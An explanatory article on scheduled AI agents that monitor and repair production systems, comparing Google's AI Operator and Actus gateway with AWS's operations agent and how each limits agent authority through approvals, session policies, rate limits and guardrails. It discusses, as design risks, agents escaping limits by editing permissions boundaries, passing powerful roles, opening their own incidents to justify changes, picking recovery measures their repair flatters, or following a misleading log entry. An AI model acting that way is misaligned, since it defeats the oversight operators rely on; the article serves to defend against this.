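# Scheduled AI agents that investigate production systems and propose changes, and how their authority is limited

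## What a scheduled agent does in a live system

A scheduled agent is an AI program that runs on a timer rather than in response to a person or an alarm. Companies use these agents to look after production, the live systems that users depend on. On each run, the agent reads measurements and logs, looks for problems and tries to find their cause. Some agents then only send a report. Others prepare a repair and ask a person to approve it, and a few make certain repairs without approval. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, does the reading and reasoning, while ordinary software fetches the data and runs the model's commands. An agent that can restart a failing server can also restart a healthy one, so its designers have to decide how much it may change and how to enforce that limit.

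### How engineers watch a live service

A large online service runs on many machines, each of which produces signals, meaning measurements, log entries or reports that may show something is wrong. Metrics are numbers that software samples over time, such as requests per second. Logs are text records of what a program did. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in Google's book on keeping services reliable, advises a team that can track only four metrics to pick latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors and saturation (how full the system is). Dashboards display metrics, and software sends an alert when a metric breaks a rule. The most urgent alert is a page, which interrupts the engineer on call (the one whose turn it is to respond) even at home or asleep.

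Engineers deliberately keep these rules simple, because people who get too many pages begin to skim them and sometimes miss a real one. Google therefore wants every page to indicate a clear failure and, outside narrow security audits, tells engineers never to trigger an alert merely because "something seems a bit weird". Pages mostly describe symptoms, such as a slow website, and the engineer has to find the cause, such as an overloaded database. Google's engineers also avoided "magic" software designed to learn thresholds or detect causes automatically.

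Using a language model to monitor a system overturns part of that advice. In *AI in SRE*, a May 2026 post on site reliability engineering (SRE) at Google, Malesevic and Heiser explain that a fixed threshold works badly when customers use the same product in very different ways. Their teams are adding alerts that respond to departures from regular behaviour. In the longer paper of the same name behind that post, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues add that conventional monitoring mainly catches known kinds of failure, because engineers tend to write alert rules after something has gone wrong. A language model can also read material that thresholds don't apply to, such as support tickets and forum posts. A scheduled agent has to work with the "a bit weird" signals that the earlier guidance kept away from the pager. But the paper concedes the old objection that many statistical oddities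 in a noisy system are harmless, and that the launch of a new feature can look just like a fault.

### Scripted repair and its limits

Automatic repair is much older than language models. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026) describes five generations of operations, from typing commands by hand to agents that act without case-by-case approval. In 2011 Facebook described a service that polled its monitoring system for alerts and ran a fixed workflow for each. If a web server's disk failed, the service confirmed the fault, took the server out of use, flagged it for a technician and put it back after the repair. Two engineers maintained the system, which by the company's count did the work of about 200 administrators, while people still handled the larger and more complex outages. Google came closer to a scheduled agent by pairing each test of a new data centre cluster's configuration with a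 script that fixed the problems the test found. Teams could run their scripts every 15 minutes, but this was safe only if each fix was idempotent, meaning that running it twice left the same result as running it once. Some fixes were not, and an unreliable test followed by an unnecessary fix could leave a system in an inconsistent state. The scripts also became outdated because engineers were making over a thousand changes a day to the systems. In another case, automation treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no storage and wiped a multi-petabyte database cluster, though live copies elsewhere prevented data loss. A fixed script handles only the cases its writer foresaw, so it cannot interpret an unfamiliar error message, compare two explanations, or detect that one of its assumptions is no longer true.

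An agent can attempt all three, though it could make the same bad inference about an empty disk. It is also less predictable. Malesevic and Heiser call today's AI-based systems "not always deterministic", so the same evidence may lead to different actions on different nights, and they see no need to replace conventional automation that already works. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the research, found four agent systems whose operators report production use or tests on production incidents. One of them, KRCA, cut diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months. Another, DualLane, had a 7.1% rate of agent-caused errors after more than a year in service. The results so far are encouraging, but every production report came from the company that built the agent, and nobody has replicated the results independently.

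### One run, from timer to record

*AgentWatch*, by Keshavanarayana and three co-authors, describes a monitoring agent for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The agent checks a customer's systems every 15 minutes. A scheduling rule starts a short program, which obtains a temporary credential and sends the agent the same prewritten request each time to summarise the alarms, critical issues and health of the resources. The agent has seven tools for collecting dashboards, logs, error patterns, alarm states and metrics from several accounts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model turns the results into a readable report, and the short program posts it to a channel in Slack, a workplace chat service. Customers can choose intervals from 5 to 60 minutes. AWS chose 15 because it was short enough to catch problems and long enough to avoid flooding people with messages.

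An agent that can also make repairs has more to do. Suppose one looks after an online shop's database and starts a scheduled run at 03:00. It reads the disk usage, traffic figures and recent logs. The disk is 80% full and has gained ten percentage points since midnight, compared with the usual one point a day. At the current rate, it will be full by 09:00. The shop's alarm threshold is 90%, so nobody has been paged.

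The agent now tests explanations. A rush of orders would fill the disk, but it would also raise traffic, and traffic is flat. A broken clean-up job would leave temporary files behind, and the logs show that the hourly job last succeeded at midnight. The agent writes a proposal, which is a specific production change that it has prepared but not carried out. It would delete temporary files more than an hour old on this one server. In a careful design, the proposal includes a dry run, which lists the files that would be deleted without deleting them, so the reviewer can check whether a running program still needs any of them.

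The agent then waits for approval, but the timer keeps starting new runs. At 03:15 a new run finds the same disk filling up and may write a second proposal for the same files. Whether it can detect the pending request depends on what the designers store between runs. In AgentWatch's sample code, the agent's memory depends on a session label that the caller supplies. The original proposal can also go out of date. By the time an engineer approves it at 07:30, somebody may have restarted the clean-up job, or a new report may be using the files. The agent therefore has to check again before it acts, and old proposals should expire.

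If the answer is no, the agent stops. If it is yes, the agent deletes the files and then checks both the disk and the shop, because a command can succeed while the service stays broken. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google's AI Operator, which responds to alerts, waits for a set period after a repair and starts a new investigation if the incident persists. Finally, the agent records what it read, which explanations it rejected, what it proposed, who approved it and what changed, since an engineer who was asleep during the run has little else to reconstruct it from.

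Researchers on self-managing computers have long described a similar cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) argues that this model only partly fits agents in the pipelines that test and release software. The model assumes a single system and a designer with full control over the loop. In a release pipeline, developers, reviewers and release managers share that control, so an agent's design also has to specify whose decision the agent waits for.

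AWS gives AgentWatch three patterns for involving people. Under "notify", the agent reports and takes no action. Under "question", it asks for guidance when it is unsure, for example about whether to attempt a repair or wake the on-call engineer. Under "review", it proposes an action, such as changing a scaling policy, and waits for a person to approve, reject or edit it. AWS presents all three as features of the system, but the seven tools it lists only collect information, and the scheduled run ends with a Slack message. AWS describes no tool for changing a scaling policy and no component that holds an action until somebody replies. A customer who followed the published architecture would have a working "notify" agent but would still have to build the mechanism that enforces "review".

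### A timer is a weaker reason to act than an alarm

AWS describes agents of this kind as event-driven, but AgentWatch's unprompted runs start on a timer. When an alarm starts a run, a measurement has already broken a rule that engineers wrote, so the agent begins with some evidence of a fault. Usually a person has received the same alert and is looking at the same system. A run started by a timer begins without that evidence and without a person already looking. An agent scheduled every 15 minutes runs 96 times a day, mostly on a healthy service, which creates many chances for false alarms. It has to decide whether anything is wrong before it can look for a cause. An engineer who opens its proposal at three in the morning has no background on the problem, and the agent's account may be the only description available.

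The trigger also affects how a run ends. AI Operator finishes when the alert clears, and it did not choose the test behind that alert. The shop's agent has no alert to clear, so it must choose its own measure of recovery, and it may choose one that its repair will improve whether or not the system has recovered. For example, deleting files lowers disk usage even if the files were unpaid invoices.

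Timers have an advantage with slow failures. Google says that monitoring a service only from the outside, as a user would see it, is "fairly useless" for problems that are coming but have not arrived. The shop's agent noticed its disk filling up three hours before the 90% alarm would have sounded. With a timer, engineers also don't have to specify in advance when a repair should start, which *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes as often the hardest part of automation. The model makes that judgement instead.

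Many products support both triggers. AWS's *DevOps Agent* lets customers create agents that run at set intervals or in response to events, and its examples of scheduled work are modest: a daily report on a database's health, or a review of the past 24 hours of logs that flags anomalies for a person. Repairs can also combine the two triggers. Facebook (2020) periodically ran a program of fixed checks on every server, and the repair system acted only when that program raised an alert. Designers could limit a scheduled agent in the same way, by letting it read data on every run but use its repair tools only when a simple, separate check confirms the fault. They would give up automatic repair of unfamiliar failures that no check covers, and handling those failures is among the best reasons to use a language model.

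### The terms for what an agent may do

Permission is what the agent's credentials allow it to do, so the shop's agent has permission to delete files on the database server. Approval is a decision, made before the action, that a specific change may go ahead now. An engineer's approval to delete tonight's temporary files doesn't cover tomorrow's.

Authority is what the agent can bring about in practice, given its permissions, the approvals it needs and every other enforced limit. It can include actions the agent has no permission to take directly. Karp gave an example in an online discussion among computer-security specialists (Nicol, Karp and Miller, 2026): if you have permission to call a service, and the service updates a database in response, you have the authority to make that update. Miller and Shapiro argued in *Paradigm Regained* (2003) that earlier analysts had underrated what some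 security designs could enforce because they looked only at the arrangement of access rights. AWS's *Observer and monitoring agents* describes these agents as passive, taking no direct action, but lists automatic remediation among the responses they can trigger. So an agent with no permission to restart a server has the authority to restart it if its report triggers a script that does.

Authority can also be narrower than permission if software enforces the difference. For example, an agent cannot delete anything alone if every deletion must go through a service that requires a sign-off. Telling the agent in its prompt to ask first does not reduce its authority.

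Blast radius is the most that one wrong action could damage. Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, recall an engineer at Google who meant to send one rack of machines for disk erasure. The rack belonged to the network that delivers content to users, and a faulty query sent every machine in that network. Cleaning up by hand took two days. The blast radius was the whole network because nothing in the erasure system capped the number of machines.

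Reversibility is how fully and quickly someone can undo a change. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes updates that leave a virtual machine running, such as attaching an extra disk, from updates that destroy the machine and build a new one. An engineer can detach the disk, but getting a destroyed machine back requires a saved copy. In the paper's tests, three of the four early agents had trouble saving one.

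The *least privilege* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the principle as restricting access to the minimum necessary for the assigned task. An agent that reports on disk space needs to read disk metrics but doesn't need a delete command. The principle is harder to apply to an agent that both investigates and repairs, because a credential broad enough for the rare repair is far too broad for the hundreds of runs that only read.

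Some changes also alter the limits themselves. Barnes and colleagues separate local interventions, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test, from changes to deployment policies and approval gates. None of the release systems they examined let an agent change those policies or gates without human approval. AWS lists changing an alarm threshold alongside modifying a resource in its examples of actions for human review, but the two carry different risks. If the shop's agent deletes the wrong files, an alarm may still wake somebody. If it raises the disk threshold from 90% to 99%, the engineer on call loses hours of warning about later faults, including any that the agent causes.

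## Google's AI Operator and the gateway that carries out its changes

Google limits its repair agents by dividing the work between two programs. AI Operator, the agent that responds to alerts, investigates a fault and chooses a repair. It then sends the requested change to Actus, an execution gateway, which is a separate service that checks an agent's requested change and alone can carry it out. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also call Actus the Actuation Agent, but they describe its safety checks as deterministic, so the same request under the same conditions should get the same result. AI Operator has no permission to redirect users' traffic itself, but it has the authority to cause a redirect whenever Actus accepts its request.

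Two research papers from the same year recommend this split, which Google already uses on live services. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) does so because an unchecked repair can do more damage than the original fault. Its proposed design tries each repair in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), estimates how far the damage could spread through dependent services, and requires a minimum confidence, which operators can adjust, that a rollback would work. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, treats the choice of repair as a constrained optimisation problem. The agent searches within a permitted set of actions, and a gate that it cannot bypass enforces policy, approvals and other checks.

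### Who does what at each level

Google grades autonomy from L0, where people do almost everything, to L4, where software manages an incident from start to finish. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define the levels in a table and again in prose, but the table heads one column "Mitigate" where the prose has "Approval". The difference matters most at L2. According to the prose, a person approves the plan and software carries it out, but in the table a person mitigates while software "actuates", which leaves it unclear who makes the change. The table below is Google's, with the labels from the prose.

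| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves | Makes the change | Directs a multi-step repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

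The prose also describes L0 as entirely manual, although the table already has software doing the monitoring.

At L3, the software takes only bounded actions in well-defined scenarios. It often notifies people but doesn't wait for them. Engineers still handle new kinds of problems that need several steps. At L4, the software would plan those steps itself, watch their effects, and try another repair or reverse one that made matters worse.

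AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer has to accept its suggestion first, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't define "minor". AI Operator also starts a new investigation after a failed repair, which resembles L4.

Matt Zelesko, Google's head of reliability engineering, gave a more cautious account at about the same time in *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, a Google podcast interview from May 2026. Zelesko encouraged broad experiments with AI in investigation, because investigating doesn't alter production. For mitigation, Zelesko said, "we definitely want a human in the loop at this point", and Google allows agents to make only a fairly limited range of changes. Both accounts could be accurate if L3 repairs are rare and small. Google has not published how many of AI Operator's repairs go ahead without a person.

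### One repair, from alert to execution

Papapanagiotou and colleagues use the example of draining a cell, a large group of machines that engineers manage as a unit. Draining a cell means removing it from the load balancer, the software that spreads users' requests across machines, so that requests go elsewhere. Suppose an alert shows that requests to one cell are failing.

AI Operator starts several investigations in parallel. It can read logs, inspect the state of production and start sub-agents for closer analysis. Its prompts include examples of how engineers investigated similar incidents. The engineer on call can watch each step and redirect the work. If AI Operator can't find the cause, or if the case falls outside its operating limits, it hands the incident and its notes to that engineer. Here it finds that a new release reached the cell just before the failures began. It chooses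 to drain the cell, which would protect users while engineers deal with the faulty release.

AI Operator can't run a drain script itself. Actus gives it a list of the repair tools it can use. Google's engineers curate this list, and Actus filters it according to circumstances. An agent can't request disk erasure if no tool on the list erases disks. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a similar restriction in the command-line assistant that Google's engineers use. The assistant's model selects from tools that accept only specified kinds of input, and each tool is labeled with its possible impact, such as "reversible" or "destructive".

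AI Operator then submits its choice for evaluation. Actus turns the request into a specific plan by filling in the details. A mistake at this stage could turn "drain the failing cell" into a command to drain a healthy one. The later checks therefore have to examine the finished plan, not just the agent's description of it.

The first check is a dry run. Google requires every tool that agents use to support one, for the benefit of the agent, the gateway and any human reviewer. Actus also confirms that the action targets an open incident, which stops an agent from changing a service where nobody has reported a problem.

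The gateway also checks for other actions already under way, because two repairs that are each safe alone can be dangerous together. For example, three equal cells might each be running at 60% of capacity. Draining one leaves the other two at 90%. If a second agent drains another cell at the same time, the last one has to handle 180% of its capacity and fails. For a drain, the gateway also verifies that there is enough spare capacity, whether a person or an agent requests it.

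A plan that passes may still be too risky to carry out without a person. Google's risk assessment takes into account releases in progress, other incidents, the time of day and the service's error budget (the amount of failure its engineers have agreed to tolerate). For example, draining a cell may be low-risk on a quiet night but is not at a regional peak. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas say that returning to an earlier version of a program is usually safe, but not while the service is receiving a configuration change. If AI Operator submits a request to act at L3 and Actus detects a raised risk score or an unusual state in production, Actus downgrades the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval.

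The downgrade adjusts the agent's authority to current conditions, which a fixed list of permissions can't do. It works only if Actus detects the danger, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how Actus calculates the risk score. The requests it flags will also tend to reach engineers during the worst outages, when they have the least time to study them.

After the change, Actus keeps checking the infrastructure to see whether the operation succeeded, while AI Operator watches whether the alert clears.

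A repair can be safe to run and still not fix the problem. In a simulated outage presented by Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, the assistant recommended a restart, and the engineer reviewed the plan, thought it looked sound and approved it. The restart failed. The assistant then found that only this one job in the cell was unhealthy and traced the fault to a recent configuration change. The tool restrictions, policy rules and human confirmation all worked as designed, but none of them tested whether a restart would solve the problem. A gateway can limit the damage from a wrong diagnosis, but the service stays broken while the agent tries again.

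In an emergency, engineers can use Actus controls that Google calls the "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 permission across all of Google's systems. Revoking L3 is the mildest option because agents can still investigate and propose repairs. Pausing may leave a change half made. Google requires agent actions to be highly interruptible, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe what happens to a drain that stops halfway.

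### The open-incident check and the timer

Requiring an open incident suits AI Operator because an alert has already come in by the time it acts. A scheduled agent often has no incident to cite. When the online shop's agent found the disk filling up, there had been no alert, so a gateway with Google's rule would refuse the clean-up. The rule would prevent scheduled agents from acting early on slow failures, which is the main advantage of running them on a timer.

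The agent could open an incident itself, but it would then supply both the request and its justification, so the check would no longer provide independent evidence of a fault. Malesevic and Heiser describe an arrangement at Google that partly avoids this. One agent looks for unusual behaviour and triggers an alert, another adds context, and automated handlers then try to fix the problem. Using a separate detector is better than letting the repair agent justify its own changes, but a harmless anomaly could still pass through all three stages without a person or a fixed rule confirming that anything was wrong. Malesevic and Heiser don't say whether an alert of this kind counts as an open incident for Actus.

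A gateway for scheduled agents could record who opened each incident and require human approval for any that an agent opened. The shop's agent would then have to wake an engineer or wait for one. The disk won't fill for six hours, so the agent could probably wait for part of that time. A faster failure will usually set off an ordinary alarm, so the incident will come from a source other than the agent.

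### Identities, credentials and rate limits

Actus can limit an agent only if the agent has no other way to change production. An agent that ran under its developer's account could skip the gateway and use any command available to the developer. Google therefore bans agents from holding standing credentials like those that give engineers access at all times. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that if an agent had such credentials, a single bad prompt could bring down Google's global serving systems.

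Each agent instead has its own identity and receives only the permissions it needs, on demand. This makes least privilege easier to apply to an agent that both investigates and repairs. A scheduled agent could have read-only permission for nearly all its runs, and receive permission to request a repair when it has one to propose.

Separate identities also allow Google's systems to reserve some actions for people. If an agent and an engineer shared a login, the systems could not distinguish their approvals, and people investigating an outage could not tell which of them had run a command. Google requires an unalterable record that links every agent action to one agent. The command-line assistant logs both what the AI proposed and what the engineer approved, so a reviewer can compare them.

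An agent can repeat a mistake much faster than a person can, so Google requires each agent to have a rate limit and a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that stops the agent after certain failures or too many actions. The gateway also enforces global limits that apply to every caller. Individual limits don't cap the total when many agents share a system. If 20 agents may each restart five servers an hour, together they can restart 100 an hour without any agent exceeding its limit. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't publish the values Google uses.

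### How an agent gets promoted

New agents start at L2. Google moves an agent to L3 for one well-defined kind of incident at a time, once its choices have matched human-verified answers at a "statistically significant" rate over a sustained period.

Those answers come from real incidents. A program called IRM Analyzer reads chat messages, incident notes and typed commands, then reconstructs what the engineers did and in what order. Google sorts the evaluation data into three grades. Software labels bronze data using rules of thumb, and human experts verify gold data. Software also generates silver data, but Google uses the gold data to calibrate how far it can trust each silver label and sets a minimum standard.

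The grades matter because an agent's score depends on the quality of the labels it is scored against. Suppose an agent proposes 100 repairs and 80 match the bronze labels. Experts recheck a sample and find that a tenth of the matching proposals were wrong and a quarter of the others were right. The agent's true precision, the share of its proposals that were correct, would then be about 77%, because 72 of the 80 matching proposals and 5 of the other 20 would be correct. Google regularly sends a varied sample of incidents to experts to estimate the gap between measured and true precision.

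Google also tests its agents every night on recent incidents and uses the results to help decide whether to deploy a new version. A language model grades the reasoning and the choice of tools, while fixed rules check that the final repair exactly matches the reference answer. An agent that recommends "roll back" gets no credit unless it names the right program and version.

This test is demanding, but it measures agreement with past engineers. An engineer may have chosen a poor repair, or a different one may have worked just as well. Replaying an old incident also can't show what a wrong answer would have broken. A test set might count restarting the wrong server and draining the wrong cell as one error each, though the second could affect far more users.

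The gold data may not be fully independent of Google's software. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, the software suggests what the repair was, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This saves tedious work, but an engineer at the end of a long outage may accept a plausible guess, which is then recorded as a human-verified answer. Google is stricter about independence in software development, where it isolates the agent that writes code from the one that tests it.

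Sample size is another difficulty. Even if an agent makes no mistakes in 300 independent cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A narrowly defined type of incident may not occur 300 times in a year. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not publish the success rate Google requires or the number of cases behind it. They also do not describe a rule for returning an agent to L2 if its nightly scores fall.

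### What Google's figures measure

Google's strongest evidence is about tools that help people. Its main measure is mean time to mitigate, the average time until engineers stop the harm to users, even if the underlying fault remains. In a controlled comparison, giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause reduced that time by 10%. The hypothesis tool is L1, and the engineers still decided what to do.

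Investigation dashboards produced a larger reduction of roughly 44%. These dashboards collect the evidence for an incident, run automated checks from a library of more than a hundred that product teams have built, and let engineers start repairs. The figure covers only the incidents that the dashboards support, not all of Google's outages, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how they made the comparison. They also report that automated anomaly detection increased the number of findings by 195%, but don't say how many of the extra findings were useful.

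The paper reports only that AI Operator itself has "successfully run across thousands of incidents". This is a count of runs, so it doesn't show how many incidents the agent resolved, how often engineers rejected its suggestions or how often a repair made things worse. The paper describes one run in which the agent found and fixed the problem and another in which it misdiagnosed the cause and failed, but it gives no error rate for the agent's own actions.

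Google's other public accounts from 2026 leave the same gap. *Agents in Action* (Peetz and Medrano Llamas), the abstract of a conference talk, describes a plan for agents to take over routine capacity alerts, stuck releases and low-impact tickets. It lists evaluation among the significant challenges but gives no results. *A peek into the future*, a Google Cloud conference session, offered customers a blueprint for moving from human oversight to "fully autonomous, self-healing operations", but its abstract contains no error rate. In October, *SRE book second edition* (Beyer and Huska, 2026) announced a rewritten version of Google's reliability book. According to ITmedia's *Googleが「SREの教科書」を10年ぶりに全面改訂* (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement, the uses of AI that Google highlights include sorting incidents, helping with reviews afterwards and predicting capacity shortages, but the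 report includes no figures for AI Operator.

Meta has disclosed a little more about its own incident agent than Google has. @Scale's *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026), the abstract of a talk on Meta's work, reports that the agent handled more than 1,000 incidents in Meta's recommendation systems and matched senior on-call engineers about 80% of the time. The match rate doesn't measure how often repairs go wrong, since an agent can disagree with an engineer and do no harm. To judge L3 at Google, an outsider would need to know how many changes AI Operator made without approval and how many of those prolonged or worsened an incident. Google stores a full trace of every run, so it probably has the data to count both.

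## Amazon's operations agent: from read-only investigator to approved changes

AWS requires a person to approve every change that its DevOps Agent (renamed AWS Ops Agent by December 2026) makes in a customer's account, whereas Google lets AI Operator make minor repairs on its own. For its first nine months, the AWS agent could make almost no changes. Google's engineers run their agent on systems they built, but AWS sells its agent to customers whose systems AWS doesn't know, so the customer sets the outer limit on what the agent can do.

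### How the agent gained authority

During the preview, AWS told customers to give the agent only read permissions. When an alarm or support ticket arrived, the agent investigated and wrote a mitigation plan, with steps to fix the problem, check the result and reverse the fix if necessary. A person then had to carry out the plan. As late as June 2026, AWS wrote that the agent's tools could not alter resources, except by opening tickets and support cases.

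AWS News Feed (2025), an index of the company's announcements, dates the preview to 2 December 2025. The later dates below come from AWS's *Document history*, a log of changes to the product's documentation.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | Public preview |
| 30 March 2026 | General release |
| 12 June 2026 | Custom agents, which customers define themselves |
| 25 August 2026 | "Directed actions" that can create or modify resources |
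| 14 September 2026 | Custom agents can start in response to events |
| 20 November 2026 | More directed actions in outside services such as GitHub and PagerDuty |
| 2 December 2026 | Operators can run a plan in stages, stop it and roll it back |

The news index lists the general release a day later, on 31 March, but AWS also says the preview ended on 30 March.

Customers could schedule agents before any agent could change their AWS resources. AWS (2026) announced on 15 June that custom agents could run at regular intervals. In August, it added ways to define those schedules from the command line and in configuration files. Amazon's operations agent also evaluates recent incidents every week by default and recommends improvements, according to AWS's *Proactive incident prevention*.

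AWS was already preparing to let the agent make changes by then. Its *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, a ready-made set of permissions for "operator-approved mutations", dates from 23 June, two months before customers could use directed actions.

### What one approval allows

AWS controls access through roles, which are identities that a program can take on temporarily. The policy attached to a role lists what the program may do. To enable directed actions, a customer registers a role for each account and then turns on a separate setting. Actions that create or modify resources are off by default, according to AWS's *What's new*.

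The role limits what the agent can ever do in the account, but the agent doesn't hold those permissions all the time. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, an independent hands-on test, Takayama (2026) explains that when an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials with a second policy, called a session policy, that covers only the approved operation and its target. AWS then allows a request only if both the role's policy and the session policy permit it. For example, if the role permits changes to every network route in an account and the operator approves one new route in one table, the agent's session can only add that route.

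AWS also maintains a list of operations that a session policy may include. If an operation isn't on the list, the agent can't perform it, whatever the role permits. A further set of guardrails blocks some operations even after an operator has approved them:

- **Deleting resources**, such as servers, storage buckets or database tables. AWS wants operators to do this themselves, with their own credentials.
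- **Changing a permissions boundary**, which is a cap on what a role can do. An agent that could edit these caps could loosen its own limits.
- **Passing a role to another service.** An agent might otherwise start a server with a more powerful role and use the server to do what the agent itself may not.

These limits don't depend on the language model following instructions. If a misleading log entry led the model to try a different operation during an approved session, AWS's access system would refuse the request. Unlike Google, AWS lets the agent make the change itself, but with a credential that permits little else. The role is the only one of these limits that customers write, so they have to trust AWS to write the session policy correctly.

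Each approval applies to one paused step. AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a reference page for programmers, describes the process. When the agent reaches an operation that needs approval, it pauses, and the service sends the operator a request with identifiers for the paused tool call and the approval. The operator's answer, either "approved" or "rejected", includes the same identifiers so that the service resumes the correct call. If two changes are waiting, approving one should not release the other.

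Approvals may not always be narrow. AWS gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as example labels for an approval button but doesn't explain what the broader choice would cover. If it covered a group of similar operations, a hurried operator could allow much more than the change on the screen.

AWS links every approval and action to the approving operator in CloudTrail, its log of account activity. At the general release, InfoQ (2026) reported that developers on Reddit had questioned the lack of an accountability model. The log partly addresses that complaint because investigators can now find out who approved a change, but it can't show whether that person understood the change.

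### One mitigation plan, from finding to repair

Takayama tried the new feature three days after its release, using two faults from a demonstration that AWS publishes. For the first, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application connect to its database. The agent investigated and wrote a plan that included restoring access. But when Takayama asked it to carry out the plan, the service blocked the operation. The role allowed changes to firewall rules, but this operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions.

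The second fault affected a NAT gateway, which lets servers on a private network reach the internet. Traffic gets to the gateway only if the network has a route to it, and the agent planned to create one. This operation was on AWS's list. Takayama told the agent in chat to go ahead, and the agent paused to request approval. After Takayama pressed "Approve", the agent added the route. Takayama then checked that the route existed and that the application had recovered.

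The test shows that the limits worked as AWS described them, including one that stopped a sensible repair. It is weaker evidence about the agent's judgement, because both faults were staged and Takayama knew the right answers, which an operator facing a real fault may not. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS just shipped an AI on-call engineer. We tested it* found that the agent was very good at collecting evidence but could "confidently point at the wrong root cause". AWS began previewing automatic reviews of the agent's investigations in November, but an operator in the middle of an outage still has to judge the plan. If the agent had misdiagnosed the second fault, the same approval could have added a useless or harmful route.

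Since 2 December, operators have been able to run a plan one stage at a time in chat. They can complete manual steps, stop partway through, or roll back changes. According to AWS's current product description, the agent shows the exact operation, its target and the rollback steps before asking for approval. It also checks that each action is safe to apply and afterwards confirms that the problem is gone.

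Stages are most useful when a plan contains several changes, because the operator can see the result of one change before approving the next. Suppose the online shop's database is slow, and the agent proposes increasing its capacity and then moving some of its traffic elsewhere. If the extra capacity solves the problem, the operator can stop and avoid the riskier second change. If it makes no difference, the diagnosis may be wrong, and the operator has reason to question the rest of the plan.

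Rollback is harder to judge because undoing the creation of something usually means deleting it, and the guardrails Takayama described reserve deletion for people. AWS's examples are all large resources, such as servers and databases, so it isn't clear whether the agent could remove a route it had just added. If it couldn't, a person would have to do that part of the rollback. A rollback also can't recover orders that customers failed to place while traffic was going to the wrong destination.

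### What the agent may do on a timer

AWS doesn't document whether a scheduled agent can use directed actions. Its rules strongly suggest that an unattended run cannot change anything in an AWS account, but they don't make clear whether the run could request permission and wait for a response.

A customer sets up a scheduled agent by writing its instructions, assigning it tools and choosing a time or interval. AWS's *Executing custom agents* gives example schedules ranging from every 30 minutes to once a month. According to AWS's *Creating a custom agent*, the agent can produce text, saved documents called artifacts, or recommendations. In November, three months after directed actions arrived, AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* still described these agents' work as generating reports, auditing configurations and analysing trends.

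AWS suggests `use_aws`, among other tools, for scheduled agents, and this same tool triggered an approval request in Takayama's test. A scheduled agent may therefore have the right tool for making a change but no operator to approve it at 03:00. AWS requires approval for every directed action, with no exception for scheduled runs.

Two other details suggest that AWS designed directed actions for conversations. AWS defines them as operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform, whereas a timer starts a scheduled run. The approval request also reaches the operator through the same API call that carries chat messages. These details don't prove that scheduled runs can't use directed actions, because AWS could deliver the request another way. Customers who need certainty would have to test this in an account with nothing valuable in it.

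A slower method fits the documented rules. Since September, custom agents have been able to send notifications while they run, so the shop's agent could alert the on-call engineer that the disk was filling up. The engineer could then open a chat, examine the evidence and ask for a repair. If the repair meant deleting temporary files, the engineer might have to do it by hand, because AWS's ban on deletion may extend to files.

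Waiting for approval inside a scheduled run would block later runs, because a custom agent can have only one run in progress at a time. If the 03:00 run paused until an engineer woke at 07:30, and didn't time out first, the agent could not start another run to look for new faults for four and a half hours, though the shop would avoid duplicate proposals.

The limits are less certain outside AWS accounts. Customers can connect their own tools to the agent, and in June AWS warned that these tools might lack the controls on its built-in ones. AWS made customers responsible for connecting them securely and recommended read-only access. The documentation for directed actions includes guidance on classifying tools. If the system treats a customer's tool that can restart servers as read-only, a scheduled agent might be able to use it without approval.

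AWS also advises customers to write boundaries into the agent's instructions, such as telling a reporting agent not to modify investigations. These instructions don't reduce the agent's authority, so AWS's other advice, to assign only the tools a task needs, gives much stronger protection.

An agent's plan can also lead another agent to make changes. AWS has published a design in which a finished mitigation plan automatically starts Kiro, AWS's coding agent. Kiro then edits the customer's code and sends the changes back to the repository. Whether a person sees the changes before they reach production depends on how the customer reviews and releases code.

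### When an operator approves the wrong change

When directed actions are on, a scheduled or alarm-driven investigation can lead to a change once an operator approves it. The agent can't act alone through this feature, and one approval doesn't give it general access. An operator can still approve a bad proposal, and the damage then depends on what the role, AWS's list and the guardrails all allow.

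The ready-made policy, according to Takayama's copy, permits every operation on every resource, except most operations in nine services that mainly handle identities, credentials and accounts. Excessive permissions have already contributed to an outage at AWS itself, in its Cost Explorer billing tool. A customer who uses this policy allows the agent very broad permissions and relies on AWS's list and guardrails to catch whatever the operator misses.

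AWS can also add to that list. In August, the service refused to change a firewall rule for Takayama only because the operation was not on the list. If AWS later adds it, customers with the ready-made policy will be able to approve such changes without editing their own role. An operator might then approve a rule that exposes a database to the whole internet when only the application needed access. The session policy would not prevent this, because it would permit the change the operator approved.

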